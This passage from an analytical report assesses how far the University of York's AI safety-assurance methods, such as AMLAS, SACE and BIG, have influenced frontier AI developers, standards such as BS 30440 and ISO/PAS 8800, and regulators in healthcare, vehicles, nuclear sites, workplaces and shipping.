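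York's own specialists have long known about the problem. Tim Kelly, who did much of the work on GSN, warned in *Are safety cases working?* (2008) about "apologetic" safety cases, which explain away a flaw because fixing it would cost too much. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a York paper on rethinking safety cases for frontier AI, cites both Kelly's article and the Nimrod inquiry.

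GSN's open layout and AMLAS's independent verification offer some protection. BIG adds traceability, so a critic can find the evidence for a claim about fairness as easily as for one about braking, but it gives the same team more claims to defend. None of this helps much unless someone who has access to the evidence and no stake in the result tries to prove the case wrong. Such scrutiny is harder to arrange for frontier AI than for aircraft, because the developer holds most of the evidence and may be in a hurry to release the model.

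### Use by frontier developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reported growing interest in safety cases from developers, governments and academics, but little clarity about what they would look like. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made the release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities depend on an internal review of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safety cases had become prominent in the policies of leading developers.

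This is evidence for the general idea, but most of it arose independently of BIG. DeepMind adopted its policy a month before Habli and colleagues published their paper. A promise to write a safety case also doesn't show that the case will be good. The visible uptake of BIG is academic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, cites it while sorting the field's arguments into types, such as comparisons with other systems and appeals to recognised standards. A published frontier-model safety case that followed BIG from the ethical claim down to the test results would be much stronger evidence, especially if outsiders had tried to find flaws in it.

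## Standards bodies and regulators, 2022 to 2026

Developers also adopt a safety method when a standard, a regulator or a large customer calls for it. The Centre's staff try to bring this about by sitting on the committees that draft standards, advising officials, running equipment trials that regulators observe, and teaching. Mark Nicholson, for example, helped write a British specification on the data that trials of automated vehicles should collect for accident investigators. According to the Centre, organisations that have taken his courses include the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Rail Safety and Standards Board and the NHS.

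None of this makes York's guidance binding. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, and officials can ignore advice. Most claims about York's influence come from the Centre or the Foundation, so it is important to check them against the standards and regulators' own documents.

### Healthcare

The first of these standards was BS 30440, which covers AI products in healthcare. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued a draft, *BS 30440 Validation framework for the use of AI within healthcare* (2022), in September 2022 and published the final version the next year. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data*, the draft referred to AMLAS and linked to a paper on human factors that grew out of one of the Programme's demonstrators. (The Foundation says the public consultation would close in December 2023. It presumably means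 2022, because BSI withdrew the draft in July 2023.)

The Foundation's claim is plausible, though it covers only the draft. Shakir Laher, who was affiliated with both NHS Digital and York, was on the panel that developed the standard. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) had examined how well AMLAS suits healthcare. Ibrahim Habli, now the Centre's research director, was a co-author.

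The standard's 18 criteria cover a product's life from inception to monitoring in use. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the developer documents evidence for each criterion and an external auditor evaluates it. The Programme funded Mark Sujan, who now works at the Centre. The criteria include carbon impact, which York's safety cases handle poorly, although an auditor still assesses only one product at a time.

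Buyers such as hospitals can require their suppliers to be certified to BS 30440, as BSI points out in *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), but the standard does not replace legislation. Two older NHS standards, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that adopt their products, are legally required in England, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Both require a risk assessment of the technology.

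NHS England is now revising these two standards. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Habli works with NHS England on the safety of healthcare AI. A citation of a York method in the revised standards would be much stronger evidence of influence than a reference in the draft of a voluntary standard.

BS 30440 has the same difficulty with general-purpose models as AMLAS. It assumes that suppliers know, or can find out, how the designers built the model. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier using somebody else's large language model may not know this. Such a supplier would fail to comply unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model, and the standard does not yet cover how to do that.

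The Centre gained a more direct link to the medicines regulator in January 2025. It was a co-applicant for CERSI-AI, a centre for regulatory science (research on how regulators should test and judge new products). Habli belongs to its executive group, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *CfAA backs safe digital health innovation through new Centre of Excellence* (2025). The University of Birmingham's *New national Centre of Excellence in AI and digital health* confirms that Birmingham hosts CERSI-AI and York is a founding partner.

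The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and its partners put a modest £6.2m into seven such centres, with up to £1m for each, according to MHRA's *Centres of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)*. Alastair Denniston, CERSI-AI's executive director, also chairs the MHRA's National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to his biography in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*. This connection may matter more than the money because York's researchers work with someone well placed to shape future rules, although CERSI-AI has no power to make rules itself.

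### Road vehicles

York's standards work is most advanced for cars. Simon Burton, the Centre's business lead, convenes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) working group on AI safety in road vehicles. The Centre says he led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles*, which ISO published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced vehicles, excluding mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and carmakers don't have to follow it unless a regulator or customer requires it.

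The specification extends two existing standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are not good enough even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that cannot cope with glare. According to the ISO draft of August 2024, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements. The draft therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, which is also York's approach. An annex gives a pattern for such an argument, but the annex is "informative", so companies can comply without using the pattern.

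The introduction's list of related publications does not include AMLAS, but it contains only documents from ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, so the absence is weak evidence about York's influence. Burton's leadership is better evidence, but he may have begun the work before he joined the Centre, so it is hard to know how much credit the Centre should get.

York's methods are easier to recognise in a worked example that BSI published a month after the specification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a system that reads road signs. Richard Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author, also sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work on vehicle electronics.

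Hawkins uses the same four data criteria, three data sets, log of development decisions and independent verification as AMLAS. The example also has 43 classes of sign, as in the AMLAS guidance. The specification leaves developers to identify the safety properties that matter for their data, so AMLAS looks like one way to meet it.

In the example, Hawkins also cites DeepCert, a technique that York's Colin Paterson and Radu Calinescu developed with others, and uses it to test how much fog the model can tolerate. The chosen model meets its accuracy target up to a level of 0.5 on a scale of artificial haze. Because Hawkins is also at York, the citation is weaker evidence than one by an outsider, but BSI published the example as guidance for industry.

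*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the more basic objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

Hawkins's example shows why this step is difficult. It starts from an unspecified limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then requires the component to detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of one. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs in 1,000 miles. If the failures are scattered evenly across the images, the car has many chances to detect each sign and will hardly ever miss one. If they all involve the same few signs, perhaps because ivy half covers them, the car could miss one sign every 1,000 miles. The component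 meets the 95% target in both cases, so someone still has to show that meeting it makes the vehicle safe enough.

John McDermid, the Centre's director, has worked more on policy. According to the Centre's news page, he and Jack Stilgoe of University College London shaped the recommendations in a 2022 report on self-driving vehicles by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. He also advised the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the Centre's account does not link his advice to any particular provision of the Act.

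In May 2024 McDermid joined the Department for Transport's College of Experts, which supports the department's chief scientific adviser. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Centre Director joins the Department for Transport's College of Experts* (2024) describes him as one of 45 external members. The appointment gives him access to officials, but with so many members it would be hard to trace a decision back to him.

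### Nuclear sites

There is better evidence from the nuclear industry that people outside York use SACE. In 2023 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency reported on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, in which regulators and industry work through a proposal together. Their report, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covers two applications, both with mock safety cases. One was a robotic glovebox. Gloveboxes are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material, and a robot could do some of that work instead of people.

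*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the experience of applying SACE to a robotic glovebox with AI. Hawkins was one of its six authors. In slides from November 2024, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA, 2024) presented SACE as part of its work on a "first of a kind" safety case for an autonomous glovebox. The UKAEA develops nuclear robots but does not regulate them, so this work is evidence that engineers find SACE useful, not that a regulator has approved it.

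The robotic arm was a separate project, also led by Hawkins and paid for by the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration, which is also behind the glovebox. In January 2025 the Centre demonstrated its work on the arm's safety to regulators and industry (Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning*, 2025). Attending did not commit regulators to accepting such an arm on a nuclear site. Imrie and Stefanakos reviewed the project that June in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (2025).

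According to its slides, ONR led a second sandbox project, whose aims included moving gradually from AI with little autonomy or effect on safety to more demanding uses. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence* thanks nine organisations, including the Centre, for collaboration, practical examples and technical expertise. This is some of the best evidence of York's involvement in ONR's more recent work because it comes from the regulator, though it does not identify what York contributed.

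Two reports that the consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR in March 2026 do not cite York's methods. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* cites ISO/PAS 8800 and two papers with York authors, one on responsibility for AI and one on gaps in assuring autonomous systems, but not AMLAS or SACE. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* concludes that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid foundation for assessing these systems.

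Adelard developed its own notation for safety cases, an alternative to York's GSN, so it may simply prefer its own tools. It agrees with York on a good deal, including SACE's recommendation to analyse the whole system before the AI component. It also expects that assuring a system that keeps learning in service will usually be infeasible, so the problem the Foundation's panel raised in 2016 is still largely unsolved. The route map advises the regulator to start with AI that has at most limited control and leave full autonomy until later.

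At the Centre's first symposium, in September 2025, Andrew White of ONR and Jonathan Thurlwell of the energy regulator Ofgem both spoke about regulating AI. The Centre's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) reports that they held similar views. British law sets goals and leaves companies to show how they will meet them, which suits new technology. A nuclear operator could therefore use SACE in its safety case even if ONR never mentions it, provided the argument convinces ONR's inspectors.

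Over 100 people attended the symposium. They broadly agreed that companies should not use AI to develop safety arguments, because the consequences of a mistake are too serious. They also concluded that engineers should consider whether a system needs AI at all before turning to AMLAS. Adelard is more open to using AI in safety work. It lists language models that help to generate safety documents among its examples of AI with minimal direct safety risk, but warns that unchecked outputs could have a significant effect.

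### Factories and other workplaces

The Work and Pensions Secretary confirmed McDermid's seat on the board of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in June 2019. The seat gave him an unusually direct way to influence priorities in workplace regulation, but the Centre does not cite an HSE rule or published strategy that adopted his advice. The HSE collaborated on ONR's second sandbox, so its staff have also had contact with York's researchers there.

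York's most recent work on industrial robots is a May 2026 briefing paper by Hawkins and McDermid, *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*. They recommend the BIG argument for factories, using autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots as examples. They present assurance as a practical foundation for adopting robots rather than a barrier.

The paper has no legal force. Its publisher, the Global Initiative for Industrial Safety, is not independent of York's funder. The initiative's launch partners were the Foundation, a Cambridge policy group and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. The UN connection could bring BIG to governments and manufacturers that would not otherwise come across it, but it does not mean that the UN has endorsed the method.

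### Ships

The audience at the Centre's maritime launch event in London included regulators, insurers, lawyers and pilots. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, when they were asked what was holding back autonomous ships, they focused on safety assurance, the business case and regulation. McDermid concluded that the first two are closely linked, because an owner will struggle to justify buying an autonomous ship without a way to show that it is safe.

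In 2025 the Centre agreed to work with DNV, a Norwegian classification society, on safety assurance for maritime autonomy. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* describes a four-year, £750,000 project called "A Star to Steer By". Habli's team will identify safety requirements for AI-based navigation, turn them into reusable safety-case patterns and test the patterns on example systems. DNV will check that the patterns are practical for operators and regulators. The project also supports two PhD students.

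This may be York's best chance of influencing practice at sea. Shipowners usually need approval from a classification society, such as DNV, to get insurance. If DNV put York's patterns into its rules, owners would have a strong commercial reason to follow them. So far DNV has promised only guidance for the industry.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) could make rules with wider force. The Centre reviewed its draft code for autonomous ships for the Foundation, and McDermid was still working with the IMO in December 2025, according to the Centre's *Staff Spotlight* (2025). Under the IMO's 2025 timetable, member states were due to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026. A mandatory code would follow by 2030 and take effect in 2032, so no version binds shipowners in late 2026.

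McDermid warns against copying rules for ships from those for cars. Carmakers define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. He argues that this idea is appealing but cannot be applied directly to ships. He sees more to learn from air traffic control, where people already direct vehicles from a distance.

### Officials and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

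In the same interview, McDermid said that officials in the governments he has advised are trying to do a good job, but that the technology is almost always "far beyond their skills and experience". He said they also face political pressure for simple solutions that do not exist, and are "vastly under-resourced" for the number and variety of systems they have to deal with.

McDermid has seen many regulators at work, so his view deserves weight, but he also runs a centre that trains and advises them, which gives him an interest in the diagnosis. Adelard partly supports his view in the nuclear sector, where it urges ONR to build capability internally and in industry. McDermid proposes that York develop general methods and then adapt them with partners in each sector, using that sector's terms.

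He had already asked the government for more help for regulators in January 2025, when it published its AI Opportunities Action Plan for using AI to increase growth and improve public services. McDermid, in *Where next for the AI Opportunities Action Plan?*, welcomed the plan but proposed changes in six areas:

- *Regions and energy:* spread the planned AI Growth Zones across the country and consider small nuclear reactors for data centres that lack renewable power.
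- *Data:* negotiate international sharing agreements so that British firms can build AI for foreign markets, and encourage competitors to share data where safety requires it.
- *Skills:* make it cheaper for universities and companies to bring in people from abroad.
- *Regulators:* give them more expertise and money, and help them agree on common approaches.
- *Assurance:* fund methods and tools over several years, and dedicate at least one Growth Zone to the subject.
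- *Government use of AI:* involve regulators in pilots of critical systems, so that a "pilot clearance" can speed up formal approval.

Some of these would benefit York directly. McDermid suggested York Central, a brownfield site in the city, as a possible location for a Growth Zone, and long-term funding for assurance would help the Centre, whose main grant ends in 2028. But his argument about regulators does not depend on York's interests. The government's AI Safety Institute concentrated on frontier AI, while most regulators deal with more conventional AI in robots, vehicles and hospitals. They need specialists in those systems too, and discovering a missing piece of evidence costs less during a pilot than during a formal application.
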